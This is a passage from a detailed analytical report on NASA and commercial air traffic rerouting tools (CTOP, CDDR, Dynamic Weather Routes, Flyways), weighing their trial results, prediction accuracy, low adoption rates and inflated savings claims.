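The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers didn't let anyone use ground stops, airborne holding or wider spacing. The retired traffic managers said the two spacing conditions would have been unworkable in real life, and they marked the points where they would have ordered a full ground stop. The researchers therefore compared CTOP with a situation the managers would never have allowed to develop. Yoo and colleagues argued that a ground stop could have made the delays much longer, but they didn't test this.

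The simulated forecasts were realistic in some ways. They included wind errors, and about a third of long-distance flights missed their ten-minute departure window. These errors seemed to have little effect. Moehlenbrink and colleagues also ran a version in which aircraft adjusted their speed in flight to arrive on time. In that version, removing the wind and departure errors outside the metering area raised the share of acceptable metering delays only from 81 to 84 percent.

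However, both systems used the correct capacity forecast of 44 an hour throughout. Yoo and colleagues warned that a bad forecast could overload metering or leave the runway underused, so the experiment left out one of the main causes of conflict between the two systems.

### Newark with a storm to the west

The next experiment, in August 2017, tested rerouting. *Impact of Different Trajectory Option Set Participation Levels*, by Yoo, Brasil and colleagues, describes a simulated storm southeast of Chicago that cut arrivals through Newark's western gate to 12 an hour. Of the 195 flights, 76 were due to arrive through that gate. The northern gate could take 24 flights an hour, the southern gate 28, and the airport 44 in total. One retired Command Center traffic manager set the rates in all 15 runs.

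Between 84 and 89 flights in each run were still on the ground and had another usable route. The researchers varied how many of these flights offered their alternative routes to CTOP, picking the flights at random. The table shows average ground delay in minutes.

| Share of eligible flights offering options | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights that offered options | – | 6.1 | 15.1 | 20.9 | 22.8 |
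| Flights that could have but didn't | 59.3 | 49.7 | 34.9 | 27.1 | – |
| Flights with no other route | 6.2 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| All flights in the program | 43.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Landings per hour | 42.1 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 44.3 |

Offering several routes helped most when few others did it. At 25 percent participation, the flights that CTOP rerouted avoided an average of 79 minutes on the ground and flew six minutes longer. At full participation, they avoided 19 minutes on the ground and flew about seven minutes longer. The first flights to leave the western queue found empty slots at the other gates, while later ones found queues there too. Flights that stayed in the western queue also benefited because it got shorter.

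The average delay for flights with no other route more than tripled as rerouted traffic arrived at their gates. Most of these flights came from the north or south, where the storm had barely affected them. Their airlines couldn't have avoided the extra delay by taking part.

Each run took about 15 minutes, and the delays and landing rates came from the schedule that CTOP produced. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well metering would have handled this traffic, or what would have happened if the storm had moved after flights had left on their detours. The researchers gave the traffic manager the capacity of each gate and didn't test CTOP's automatic revision function, which they thought could make the system less stable.

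Every airline in the simulation treated an extra minute of flying as equal to one and a half minutes of ground delay. According to NASA, another study in the project found that errors in airlines' cost figures could significantly affect delays and throughput.

### LaGuardia and the early adopters

Airlines worried about losing slots to competitors, and system-wide averages couldn't settle that concern. In March 2018, NASA invited 12 members of a joint FAA and industry team to a workshop to look at the results airline by airline. They came from American, Southwest, United, the Command Center, the New York and Cleveland centers, and FAA headquarters. Their organizations would have to use CTOP, but in the simulation they played airline representatives, and nobody did a traffic manager's job. Participants from the three airlines represented their own companies, and others were assigned Delta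 and JetBlue.

The scenario had 185 flights heading for LaGuardia, with demand of 40 to 43 an hour against a capacity of 36. A storm in the Cleveland center's airspace cut the western flow to four an hour. CTOP covered 142 of the flights, including 79 from Delta, 34 from American, ten from Southwest, four from United and three from JetBlue. Hodell and colleagues reported these results, in total hours:

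| Who offered options | Delta ground delay | American | Southwest | United | JetBlue | All flights | Extra flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48.3 | 33.6 | 21.1 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 118.5 | – |
| Delta only | 17.1 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 52.9 | 3.3 |
| The other four airlines | 34.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 48.5 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 23.7 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 44.6 | 5.0 |
| Nobody, but representatives rerouted flights by hand | 19.7 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 44.0 | 6.8 |

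A few figures vary between versions of the study. *Demonstrating the Early Adopter Benefits of Submitting Multiple Trajectory Options for Airlines*, the conference slides by Hodell, Smith and colleagues (2020), puts Delta's delay in the first run at 43.3 hours.

Offering options reduced Delta's delay whether or not the other airlines offered them. Its delay fell from 48.3 hours to 17.1, with 3.3 hours of extra flying, when the others didn't offer options, and from 34.4 hours to 23.7 when they did. American also did better in both cases, although it always acted together with the other three airlines. Delta, American, Southwest and United each had their lowest delay when they offered options and their main competition didn't, which Hodell and colleagues called the "early-adopter" effect.

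Airlines that offered no options also gained a lot. When only Delta offered options, American's delay halved and United's fell by 65 percent, about the same proportion as Delta's. American saved about 30 minutes per flight and Delta 24, although only Delta had to fly the detours. Delta did worse when it was the only airline not offering options. Its delay fell by 29 percent, while American's fell by 81 percent. According to the slides, participants were happy to see other airlines benefit, but only if their own benefited more, a condition that the Delta-only run doesn't clearly meet.

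JetBlue was the exception. All three of its flights came from the south and had no practical alternative, so their average delay rose from ten minutes to 34 when everyone took part. The participant playing JetBlue said, "Either way they are just stuck," and thought the flights would also have been delayed under normal practice.

Delay fell from 118.5 hours to 44.6, but Hodell and colleagues acknowledged that the first figure was unrealistic because airlines would see a storm like this coming and file new routes. The last run was meant as a fairer comparison and produced 44.0 hours of delay. The representatives rerouted 31 flights, compared with CTOP's 23, which added 1.8 hours of flying. CTOP's solution was about 4 percent cheaper under the study's assumption that an hour in the air costs as much as an hour and a half on the ground.

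CTOP had the advantage of data on every airline's flights, while the representatives had to guess what the others would do. They assumed that the busy southern flow was full and sent 22 flights from the west to the north. But they also had a prepared list of routes and had seen the results of the earlier runs, advantages that dispatchers wouldn't have in a real storm.

The simulations probably overstate the advantage of going first for the same reason. When only Delta offered options, the other airlines' flights had to stay on their original routes, whereas real dispatchers would have moved some of them by hand. The runs also don't settle Estes and Ball's concern about hidden routes, because each airline offered either all of its available options or none. NASA ran each case once, for one airport and one storm, and JetBlue's result shows that outcomes depend heavily on where an airline's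 flights come from.

### Little evidence on workload

In the August 2016 experiment, NASA's researchers inferred controllers' workload from the delays that metering assigned, rather than asking controllers to rate it. They used limits suggested by the retired specialists. In the outer part of the metering area, a delay of under five minutes counted as manageable and one of ten minutes or more as unacceptable. CTOP cut the number of unacceptable delays there from nine to zero in both traffic samples. Nearer the airport, where the limit was four minutes, unacceptable delays fell from 42 to 22 in one sample but rose from 12 to 13 in the other, in which transatlantic flights arrived in a bunch. No controllers handled those delays, because the inner area was unstaffed.

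The project asked traffic managers about the work of setting up CTOP. *Evaluation of Multiple Flow Constrained Area Capacity Setting Methods* (Hodell, Yoo and colleagues, 2018) compared entering the rates by hand with using a NASA tool that divides an airport's capacity among the arrival flows in proportion to demand. According to NASA, the tool was faster and reduced task load and difficulty, while delays and throughput stayed about the same. NASA (2020) described the manual method as "very labor intensive, time consuming, and prone to errors".

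This supports the complaint that CTOP was hard to use and suggests that better software could help. The comparison was between ways of setting up CTOP, so it doesn't show that a traffic manager running CTOP has less to do than one running ordinary reroutes and an airspace flow program. The Newark and LaGuardia experiments also included no software failures or deliberately bad recommendations, so they didn't test whether a traffic manager would catch either.

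### Handing the idea to the FAA

In 2020, NASA researchers published a larger test that used three months of real traffic and weather data in a simulation without human participants. In clear weather, the combined system again reduced last-minute delays for short flights, with little effect on total delay. In storms, it reduced delays and allowed more landings. The larger test makes it less likely that the earlier results came from an unusual choice of traffic or weather, but it was still a simulation.

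The project ended that year. NASA's *Integrated Demand Management Summary Report* rated the concept at technology readiness level 4 out of 9, roughly the stage of a working laboratory test. NASA gave the FAA the procedures and software specifications for a field trial, but the summary contains no field results. NASA noted that combining CTOP with metering depended on wider use of each tool on its own.

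To spare dispatchers from producing options by hand, NASA researchers had also begun generating routes from records of past flights and training software on past flight plan changes to predict which routes controllers would accept.

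## NASA's departure reroute service in Texas

In November 2020, NASA began testing trajectory option sets on real departures from Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport and Dallas Love Field. The test was the third phase of Airspace Technology Demonstration 2 (ATD-2), which began with departure scheduling at Charlotte, North Carolina. Unlike CTOP, the Texas system identified individual flights that could save time by changing routes shortly before pushback, and it left the decision to the airline and air traffic staff.

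The two airports are about ten miles apart and share the airspace of one approach control facility. Flights leave that airspace through 16 points called departure fixes, four on each side. If thunderstorms close three of the four eastern fixes, eastbound flights from both airports must use the fourth, often with extra spacing, and aircraft queue on the ground. Meanwhile, the southern fixes may be nearly empty, and a flight to Miami can use one without going much farther.

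*ATD-2 Field Evaluation of Pre-Departure Trajectory Option Set Reroutes* (Coupe, Bhadoria and colleagues, 2022) described two other uses. When a storm clears and the eastern side reopens, flights that controllers have already moved to a long detour stay on it, but the software can suggest a shorter route. In good weather, a flight parked on the west side of Dallas/Fort Worth may take off sooner on a route that uses a nearby western runway.

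The first version relied on a hand-built map of each airport's parking gates, taxiways and runways, along with local rules about which runway served which fix. These took too much work to create for every airport. In 2022 NASA introduced Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute (CDDR), a version that learns these patterns from data. It runs on NASA's Digital Information Platform, a cloud system that delivers software to airlines and air traffic facilities without NASA installing equipment there.

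### From forecast to clearance

CDDR combines FAA flight data, weather, the airport's broadcast of the runways in use, and current traffic restrictions. It first predicts which runways the airport will use and in which direction, then assigns each departure a predicted runway. Next, it predicts how long the flight would take to taxi to that runway with nothing in its way. It adds this time to the airline's estimate of when the flight will be ready to leave the gate to get the earliest possible takeoff time. The software also predicts when arrivals will land, because they use some of the same runway capacity.

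In *Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, Coupe, Amblard and colleagues (2023) trained a separate XGBoost model for each of these predictions on archived records of the same data. XGBoost combines many decision trees. A scheduler that doesn't use machine learning then counts the flights due to use each runway and departure fix, applies the known closures and spacing, and calculates a takeoff time for every flight. It repeats this every 30 seconds.

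The scheduler then repeats the calculation as if one flight had taken a different route. If the flight would take off earlier, and the saving exceeds the relative trajectory cost that the airline has set for that route, the flight appears on the airline's screen as a candidate. For example, if the software predicts 35 minutes between pushback and takeoff on a flight's filed eastern route and 18 on a southern route, the saving is 17 minutes. The flight becomes a candidate if the airline has given the southern route a cost of ten. The screen also shows the predicted effect on the flight's arrival time and on other departures.

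Airline staff decide whether to request the new route. The system lets them do so even after the usual 45-minute cutoff for flight plan changes, which is useful to airlines because storms and restrictions can change a lot in that time. *NASA ATD-2 Trajectory Option Set Prototype Capability for Rerouting Departures* called the system the first shared tool that let airlines and air traffic staff coordinate using option sets.

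A request sets off an alert on NASA screens, which the trial put in both towers, the approach control facility and the Fort Worth en route center. If air traffic staff approve the request, the dispatcher and pilot confirm that they accept the route. Air traffic staff then amend the flight plan in the FAA's computer, and the pilot gets a new clearance. The software offers only coded departure routes that the airlines and the FAA have already vetted.

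### How good the predictions are

NASA ran the old and new versions side by side from late April to mid-September 2022. The takeoff figures cover American's mainline flights at Dallas/Fort Worth and Southwest's at Love Field, and the other figures are for Dallas/Fort Worth.

| Prediction | Older version | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct departure runway | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Correct arrival runway | 56.4% | 63.0% |
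| Landing time within 2 minutes | 66.1% | 78.9% |
| Takeoff time within 5 minutes, Dallas/Fort Worth | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Takeoff time within 5 minutes, Love Field | 57.9% | 73.8% |

The new version's departure runway result is better than it looks, because it came within one percentage point of the older version without needing the plan that version relied on. Air traffic staff had entered that plan, which assigned runways by departure fix, so the older version wasn't really predicting the runway.

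Taxi time predictions are harder to check because few aircraft taxi to the runway without being slowed by others. Coupe, Amblard and colleagues could only compare the two versions with each other. The new version predicted taxi times about a minute and a half longer on average, and nobody knows which version was more accurate.

The errors in predicted takeoff times are large compared with the time a reroute saves. Even at pushback, the prediction for Dallas/Fort Worth was wrong by more than five minutes for over a third of flights, while the average reroute in the trials saved less than nine minutes. The predicted saving could still be more accurate than the predicted takeoff time for either route. A flight that is slow to start its engines, for example, would take off late on either route, so the error would cancel out. NASA can't test this directly because each flight takes only one route.

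### Few reroutes, and how NASA counted the savings

The first trial ran from November 22, 2020, to September 17, 2021, with American, Southwest and Envoy, a regional airline owned by American. Of 363,944 departures, 216,391 were flights by these airlines that had an alternative route available. Zelinski, Arneson and colleagues (2025) gave figures for a later year in *Extrapolating the Sustainability Benefits of Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*.

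| | Nov. 2020–Sept. 2021 | May 2022–April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates offered to airlines | 1,569 | 1,188 |
| Requests from airlines | 307 | 115 |
| Requests approved by air traffic staff | 112 | 59 |

In the first trial, air traffic staff approved about one reroute every three days, or one for every 1,900 eligible flights. Pilots refused five of the approved reroutes, and air traffic staff approved two others but didn't amend the flight plans. Three crews had trouble entering the route, a change in the airport's direction of operation affected two reroutes, and NASA set aside seven flights as outliers. NASA, the airlines and the FAA agreed to use 86 flights to calculate the savings.

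Coupe and Saxena (2024), in *Towards Sustainable Aviation with Efficient Airspace Operations*, reported on another 108 reroutes between January 2022 and May 2024, also after exclusions. These are the averages per rerouted flight:

| | 2020–21 (86 flights) | 2022–24 (108 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted takeoff saving | 9.6 min | 12.8 min |
| Reported takeoff saving | 8.1 min | 8.7 min |
| Reported arrival saving | 8.7 min | 9.1 min |
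| Predicted takeoff saving, including other flights | 19.8 min | 29.8 min |
| Fuel saved, including other flights | 649 lb | 777 lb |

The total reported fuel saving was about 55,000 pounds in the first trial and 84,000 pounds in the second period. NASA calculated the reported time savings as follows:

takeoff saving = predicted taxi time on the filed route − actual taxi time on the new route

arrival saving = takeoff saving − extra flying time

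The extra flying time is the difference in distance divided by the planned speed. If the flight in the earlier example takes off 21 minutes after pushback instead of the predicted 18, its takeoff saving is 35 − 21, or 14 minutes. If the southern route is 30 nautical miles longer and the planned speed is 450 knots, the flight spends four more minutes in the air, so its arrival saving is ten minutes.

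The 35 minutes in that sum is a forecast, so the "actual" savings are partly predicted. In the 2022 comparison, flights at Dallas/Fort Worth took off an average of 1.7 minutes earlier than the new version predicted. If the forecasts for rerouted flights had the same bias, NASA overstated the savings by about that much. The bias could be larger for these flights because the software selects flights with a long predicted delay on the filed route, and some qualify only because the prediction was too high.

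Actual savings were 8.7 minutes, about a third less than the predicted 12.8, though Coupe and Saxena called the gap slight. The comparison also can't reveal an error in the filed-route forecast, because both figures use the same forecast.

The savings for other flights are all predictions, based on the scheduler's estimate of how much sooner they would take off once the rerouted flight leaves the queue. Relying on predictions matters most for the fuel figures. According to Zelinski and colleagues, aircraft burned an average of about 26 pounds of fuel a minute while taxiing and 86 in the air. At the taxi rate, the 17 minutes of predicted savings for other flights in 2022–24 would account for about 440 of the 777 pounds.

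At the same rates, a reroute can save time without saving much fuel. In the example, 14 fewer minutes on the ground save about 360 pounds, but four more minutes in the air burn about 340. Some flights in the trials used more fuel than they would have on their filed routes, which an airline might accept to stay on schedule.

Flights recovering from a storm had the largest improvement in arrival time. In the first trial they took off 4.7 minutes earlier on average but arrived 29.5 minutes earlier, because the new route replaced a long detour. Flights avoiding a current restriction took off 13.9 minutes earlier and arrived 9.8 minutes earlier. Flights rerouted in good weather took off and arrived 4.9 minutes earlier.

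### Why most suggestions went nowhere

Airlines passed over about 80 percent of candidates in the first trial and 90 percent in the later year. Zelinski and colleagues thought staff shortages and workload were among the main reasons. They also pointed to a gap in the software, which accounted for restrictions near Dallas but not for storms farther along the route. Many candidates were flights on a long route that the software suggested moving back to the usual shorter one. The dispatcher may have chosen the long route because weather was blocking the short one, in which case checking and dismissing the suggestion only added work.

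The restriction data can also be incomplete. Facilities enter restrictions by hand in a national log, and Zelinski and colleagues found that facilities used different names for the same things and that busy staff sometimes left entries out. CDDR draws on other sources too, but if a restriction is missing from every source, the scheduler may recommend a route that isn't open.

Air traffic staff approved 37 percent of the requests in the first trial, including all 11 from Love Field and about a third of the 296 from Dallas/Fort Worth. On good-weather days, approvals tracked requests fairly closely. The link was weaker during storms and restrictions, which Coupe, Bhadoria and colleagues attributed partly to high workload. Staff therefore had the least time to consider requests in the conditions where reroutes could save the most. The published counts don't separate requests that staff refused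 from those they never got to.

The time needed to deliver a clearance also mattered. If an aircraft has a digital link with air traffic control, the controller can send the route as a message and the crew can load it into the flight computer, which takes about a minute. Without the link, the controller reads out the whole route and the pilot types it in, which can take four or five minutes. Aircraft with the link accounted for 33 percent of requests but 54 percent of approvals, which implies an approval rate of about 60 percent with the link and 25 percent without it. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as airline or destination.

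NASA's screen let airlines and air traffic staff agree on a reroute without a phone call. However, air traffic staff had to check the request on that screen and then amend the flight plan in the FAA's own systems. Many of the requests were also extra work, because airlines previously couldn't file these changes so late. Coupe, Bhadoria and colleagues reported complaints about the longer clearances but didn't count calls or collect workload ratings, so the trial doesn't show whether coordination took more or less time overall.

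### Learning from old decisions

Software trained on past decisions could reduce wasted requests by predicting which routes people would accept. NASA researchers have tried this in two studies, neither of which was part of the live service.

Evans and Lee (2019), in *Using Machine-Learning to Dynamically Generate Operationally Acceptable Strategic Reroute Options*, tried to predict which reroutes traffic managers would approve. They collected 3,443 flight plan changes from the summer of 2015 that traffic managers had probably initiated. The FAA doesn't record the reroutes that traffic managers reject, so Evans and Lee labeled 5,913 other routes unacceptable because nobody had chosen them, though they were well used and the same flights could have flown them.

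The best model classified 96 percent of the examples correctly. For a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Newark, it gave a score of 0.85 to a route very close to the one the flight had received, and 0.4 or less to the longest detours. Evans and Lee acknowledged that some of the "unacceptable" routes might have been fine, since traffic managers may have preferred another route or nobody may have requested them. The model therefore predicts what traffic managers used to do, which can differ from what they would accept.

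The software considers only routes that appear in past flight plans, and from each group of similar routes it keeps the one whose segments have been used most. If the FAA redesigns the airspace, a new route has no history and is never scored, while the old route may still score well. Evans and Lee took their route histories from the months just before their test case so that the named points along the routes would likely match. They also tested the model on examples from the same summer as its training data, so the 96 percent figure is little evidence of how it would perform after such a change.

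Software that relies on past approval rates could keep recommending a route long after a facility has begun refusing most requests for it. Suppose a facility has approved 90 of 100 requests for a southern route, then changes its procedures and can accept only one in five. After 50 more requests, the overall approval rate would still be 67 percent (100 of 150). Software that recommends any route with a rate above half would keep recommending this one until airlines had made more than 130 requests under the new procedures. Airlines in Texas made only 115 requests for all routes combined in the year to April 2023. If nobody recorded the refusals, the calculated rate would never fall and the software would continue to recommend the route.

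CDDR records which requests air traffic staff approved. Staff approved a smaller share of requests in storms, partly because they were busy. A model trained on these records might classify storm reroutes as unacceptable and keep recommending that airlines not request them, even after the facility had hired more people or got better software.

In the second study, *Quality of Candidate Flights and Submission Prediction in Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*, Youlton, Amblard and Coupe (2024) trained models to predict which candidates airlines would request. They used candidates from April to September 2022 for training and those from the following September to March for testing. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, but always predicting "no" would have been right 89 percent of the time, because airlines requested only 44 of the 391 candidates in the test period. On a measure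 that gives equal weight to the requested and unrequested groups, the model scored 61 percent, compared with 47 percent for always predicting "no".

Youlton and colleagues also gave each candidate a quality score based on six factors, such as the predicted saving and whether the aircraft had a digital link. With equal weights, flights with higher scores were slightly more likely to be requested in the first period but much less likely in the second. With better weights, the trend ran in the same direction in both periods but was far weaker in the second. The numbers are small, and hidden factors such as distant weather may explain some of the change. Still, the pattern from one storm season weakened or reversed the following winter, without any known redesign of the airspace.

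The live service is less prone to this kind of error because it chooses among vetted routes using predicted delays and doesn't predict approvals. Past practices can still affect its forecasts of runways and taxi times. In one snapshot of 96 runway predictions at Dallas/Fort Worth, the model was right 88 percent of the time when all its inputs were correct and 81 percent when at least one input, such as the departure fix, was wrong. The software uses a default if an essential input is missing, and it replaces a prediction that contradicts the airport's operating direction.

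NASA's engineers also compare the model's live accuracy with its accuracy in training, and track it over months to see whether it is drifting. These checks can reveal a change only after the model has begun to make mistakes. The 2022 test period included a change at Love Field, where construction left only one runway open for most of the summer. Coupe, Amblard and colleagues excluded Love Field from the runway comparison because predicting the runway had become trivial, so the results don't show how accurate the model would be after a less obvious change.

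In September 2024, NASA hired ATAC, a California company, to develop explanations for the predictions of CDDR's machine-learning components. A good explanation might help a dispatcher notice that a suggestion depended on the wrong departure fix, but it wouldn't reveal a storm or a new procedure that was missing from the data.

### Houston and the handover

The service spread to more airlines after the first trials. Travel Weekly's *NASA continuing work with airlines to reduce delays* reported five-year agreements with American, Southwest, Delta, United and JetBlue. By 2025, according to Zelinski and colleagues, American and Southwest were using the service every day in Texas. NASA's *DIP Spotlights Issue #6* reported that United approved it for use in January 2025, after NASA had helped with the airline's internal safety risk assessment and trained 41 of its coordinators and managers. United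 planned to use it with the Houston en route center.

NASA has since renamed the service. *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*, an undated NASA summary for organizations taking over the technology, reports 3,870 candidate reroutes in the Houston area in fiscal 2025, of which airlines approved 62 percent. If the two figures measure the same thing, this would be a big improvement on Dallas, where airlines requested between 10 and 20 percent. NASA doesn't say how many reroutes air traffic staff approved or how many flights flew them.

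NASA also says each rerouted flight saved close to an hour of delay across all flights in the area, compared with 20 and 30 minutes in the earlier reports. It projects savings of about 1,800 hours a year if the ten busiest suitable terminal areas adopt the service.

NASA's figure of 1,800 hours is probably based on every candidate getting its new route. Zelinski and colleagues used two models to make projections for ten terminal areas. The models gave 1,956 and 1,632 hours if every candidate was rerouted, but only 113 and 95 hours at the approval rates seen in Dallas. NASA may have updated the projection since then, but its figure is almost exactly the average of 1,956 and 1,632.

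Both models were trained only on Dallas data, and Zelinski and colleagues said they couldn't validate them elsewhere without field data. The Houston count suggests that the models' projections may be far too low. The larger of the two was 10,526 candidates a year for all ten areas, and Houston, the second least busy, produced more than a third of that number by itself. More candidates won't save much time unless dispatchers and air traffic staff can handle them.

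NASA's *Digital Information Platform Overview*, updated in February 2026, still presented the rerouting tool as part of a research program. NASA is now transferring the software, specifications and training materials to the FAA and the airlines. The FAA and the airlines still have to evaluate the tool further, write procedures for it and connect it to their own systems. After the first trial, Coupe, Bhadoria and colleagues recommended a single integrated system for air traffic staff, as a way to get more requests approved.

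## Reroute advice for airline dispatchers: Dynamic Weather Routes and Flyways

Airlines can also look for better routes themselves and ask the FAA to approve them. NASA's service in Texas helps them do this for flights still on the ground. Dynamic Weather Routes, an older NASA tool that American Airlines began testing in 2012, did it for flights already in the air. Flyways, a commercial product from Air Space Intelligence, has helped Alaska Airlines' dispatchers plan routes since 2021. With both tools, the dispatcher decides whether to use a suggestion, and air traffic control decides whether to approve it.

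### Finding detours that are out of date

Dispatchers file flight plans an hour or two before takeoff and leave a wide margin around forecast thunderstorms. The storms may move or fade during the flight, and busy staff can easily miss the chance to shorten the route.

*Integration of Dynamic Weather Routes Automation with Air/Ground Data Communications* (McNally, Gong and Sahlman, 2015) described how NASA's software searched for these chances. Every 12 seconds, the software took in new radar tracks and flight plans and looked for routes with a large bend, which usually means a flight is going around weather. It then tested a straight line from a point about five minutes ahead of the aircraft to a later point on the filed route. The software limited how far along the route this later point could be, which kept the shortcut from interfering with arrivals at the destination.

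The software calculated the flying time on both routes, allowing for wind, and checked the straight-line shortcut against a storm forecast that covered the next two hours in five-minute steps. A weather model used the intensity and height of each storm to mark out areas that pilots would probably want to avoid. If the shortcut crossed one of these areas, the software tried adding one or two turning points, and it could do the same to avoid other aircraft. If the resulting route saved at least five minutes, the software added the flight to a list and played the sound of a cash register.

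Suppose a flight has 450 nautical miles left on a detour with two equal legs, and the straight-line route is 390 miles. At 450 knots, ignoring wind, the shortcut saves eight minutes. If the remaining storm requires a turning point that adds 15 miles, the shortcut saves six minutes and the flight still goes on the list. If the straight line is clear but the flight spends 12 minutes waiting for permission, it flies 90 miles of the detour in that time, and the shortcut from there saves only six minutes.

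The software treated crowded sectors differently from storms. It displayed the predicted congestion on each route but didn't rule out a shortcut through a full sector, so the airline's staff had to judge whether to ask for it.

### The trial at American Airlines

In July 2012 NASA installed the tool at American's operations center in Fort Worth, at the desk where the airline's coordinators deal with FAA facilities. The trial at first covered only American's flights in the Fort Worth center's airspace. *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. A coordinator checked a suggested route, changed it if necessary, printed a picture of it and took the printout to the flight's dispatcher. A dispatcher who agreed could send the route to the cockpit as a text message. The pilots then decided whether to ask the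 controller for it by radio.

NASA and American agreed on rules with the Fort Worth center to limit the extra work for its controllers. American wouldn't request shortcuts for flights that had just left Dallas/Fort Worth, meaning those below 24,000 feet or within 100 nautical miles of the airport. It also wouldn't request them for flights that were in an overloaded sector or whose new route would enter one within 30 minutes.

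In the first three months, the software found shortcuts for 637 of American's flights. The airline's staff had time to evaluate 156 of these shortcuts and accepted 71. They rejected others because the route crossed the streams of aircraft descending into Dallas, conflicted with a reroute already in force, passed too close to a storm or entered a crowded sector. The researchers could attribute only 11 reroutes to the software, which saved a total of 78 minutes.

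American used the tool more after that, but still did not adopt most of its suggestions. From January 2013 to September 2014, its staff evaluated 22 percent of them and accepted 62 percent of those. Flights achieved only 37 percent of the time savings predicted for the reroutes that dispatchers sent to crews. Overall, American saved about 5 percent of the 62,899 minutes that the suggested reroutes could have saved.

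*Dynamic Weather Routes* (Lee, Gong and colleagues, 2015) reported a final result for 2013 and 2014 of 3,949 minutes saved on 624 flights, or about six minutes per flight on less than one flight a day. Some of these flights would probably have received a shortcut without the tool, because pilots already ask for them and controllers already offer them. An earlier version of the paper found that American's flights saved about 20 percent more time than other airlines' flights, so the tool's contribution may have been much smaller than the totals. Borchers (2014) also found that most of the potential savings on routes American accepted in 2013 came from direct routes in clear weather.

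### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Flyways starts earlier, while the dispatcher is still choosing a route. Alaska's dispatchers used to pick from a short menu of prepared routes, such as one from Seattle to Boston for a westerly wind and another for a southerly wind. *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021) reported that Flyways predicts where every other aircraft will be, where congestion will build up, and how storms will form or fade. It then creates a custom route and suggests it to the dispatcher if it would use less fuel than the prepared one. It can revise the suggestion several times in the two hours before takeoff.

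The software consists of several machine-learning modules, some trained on past data and others by trial and error in a simulation. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that keeping the modules separate made it easier to show dispatchers the reasons for a recommendation. For airline staff who deal with the FAA, Flyways also predicts where demand will exceed capacity and simulates how an FAA restriction would affect the airline's flights, according to Air Space Intelligence's *Network Management*.

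In a trial before the 2021 launch, Flyways found a better route for 64 percent of Alaska's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its recommendations, according to an announcement quoted in FLYING's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*. At those rates, it changed the route of about one flight in five. Pasha Saleh, Alaska's director of flight operations, gave Kahn two reasons why dispatchers turned suggestions down. Flyways might send a flight toward a storm that it predicted would clear before the aircraft arrived, and a dispatcher might not want to take that chance. Dispatchers also knew that the FAA prefers certain routes and might reject an alternative.

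Alaska expected its dispatchers to accept more suggestions as they got used to the software. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) quotes a manager at the airline who said early skepticism faded quickly once dispatchers saw the results, but it gives no newer acceptance rate.

All the figures on savings come from Alaska. The airline told Kahn that the trial saved 5.3 minutes per flight and 480,000 gallons of fuel in total. By 2026 it claimed savings of about a million gallons a year and "tens of thousands of hours in the air". A million gallons is about 0.13 percent of what Alaska burned annually before the pandemic. The fuel and time figures also don't fit together well. At the 86 pounds a minute that NASA's researchers used for airborne flights in Dallas, a million gallons is enough for about 1,300 hours of flying. The hours may be a total since 2021, but even five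 years at that rate would give only 6,500. Neither article explains how Alaska estimated the time and fuel that flights would have used on the routes they didn't fly.

### What "over 40 percent" means

Air Space Intelligence says its platform "actively manages over 40% of all US air traffic". The claim appears in Joby Aviation's press release *Joby and Air Space Intelligence Partner to Prepare U.S. Airspace* (2026), which does not explain how the figure was calculated. The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing* (2026) repeated the claim as fact, while Daleo's *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management* attributed it to the company.

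The number is probably the combined market share of the company's airline customers. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics gives Delta 17.9 percent of the domestic market, United 17.2 percent and Alaska 7.1 percent for the year to July 2026, a total of 42.2 percent. If so, the number includes flights whose dispatchers ignored Flyways or never opened it. Rose names Delta and United as customers but doesn't say how much they use the software.

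Market share is also a poor measure of air traffic. Alaska operates about 1,500 flights a day, roughly 3 percent of the 45,000 that The Next Web gives for the whole country. That is less than half its share of the domestic market. If the rates from the 2021 trial applied to all of Alaska's flights, its dispatchers would use a Flyways route on about 300 a day, less than 1 percent of US traffic.

"Manages" is also misleading, because Flyways advises airline dispatchers and the FAA manages the traffic. The FAA has since hired the same company to build SMART, but the 40 percent claim is older than that contract. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that airlines with about 40 percent of the domestic market are customers.

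### Requests as work for controllers

The FAA must approve every suggestion that a dispatcher accepts. A route filed with the help of Flyways, like other changes made well before departure, takes none of the sector controllers' radio time, although the FAA may still reject or change it. With Dynamic Weather Routes, the request usually reached a controller by radio while the flight was in that controller's sector. The controller had to consider the traffic along the new route, enter the route in the computer and clear the pilot to fly it.

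Controllers may also hesitate to approve a large route change in bad weather, because it affects sectors they can't see. NASA's simulations suggested that they would act faster if the request came from their own traffic management unit, since they would know that someone had already coordinated it with facilities farther along the route. American's coordinators sometimes phoned that unit first, which shifted some of the controller's work to a traffic manager.

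Between May and September 2014, American's dispatchers accepted shortcuts for 70 flights that would each save at least ten minutes. NASA found that 44 of these flights later received a route change that saved at least a minute. The change came an average of 11.9 minutes after the dispatcher accepted the suggestion. Controllers may have refused requests from some of the other 26 flights, and some crews may never have asked, but NASA didn't count refusals.

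Controllers also often approved a different route from the one the airline had chosen. Evans, Sridhar and McNally reported in *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes* that only 40 percent of accepted suggestions led to a route change with a measurable saving within half an hour, and that air traffic control had modified the route in most of those cases. They found that familiar routes might matter more to controllers than to dispatchers. Among the 70 flights, straight shortcuts achieved 57 percent of the expected savings, compared with 42 percent for routes with extra turning points, which take longer to read out and type in.

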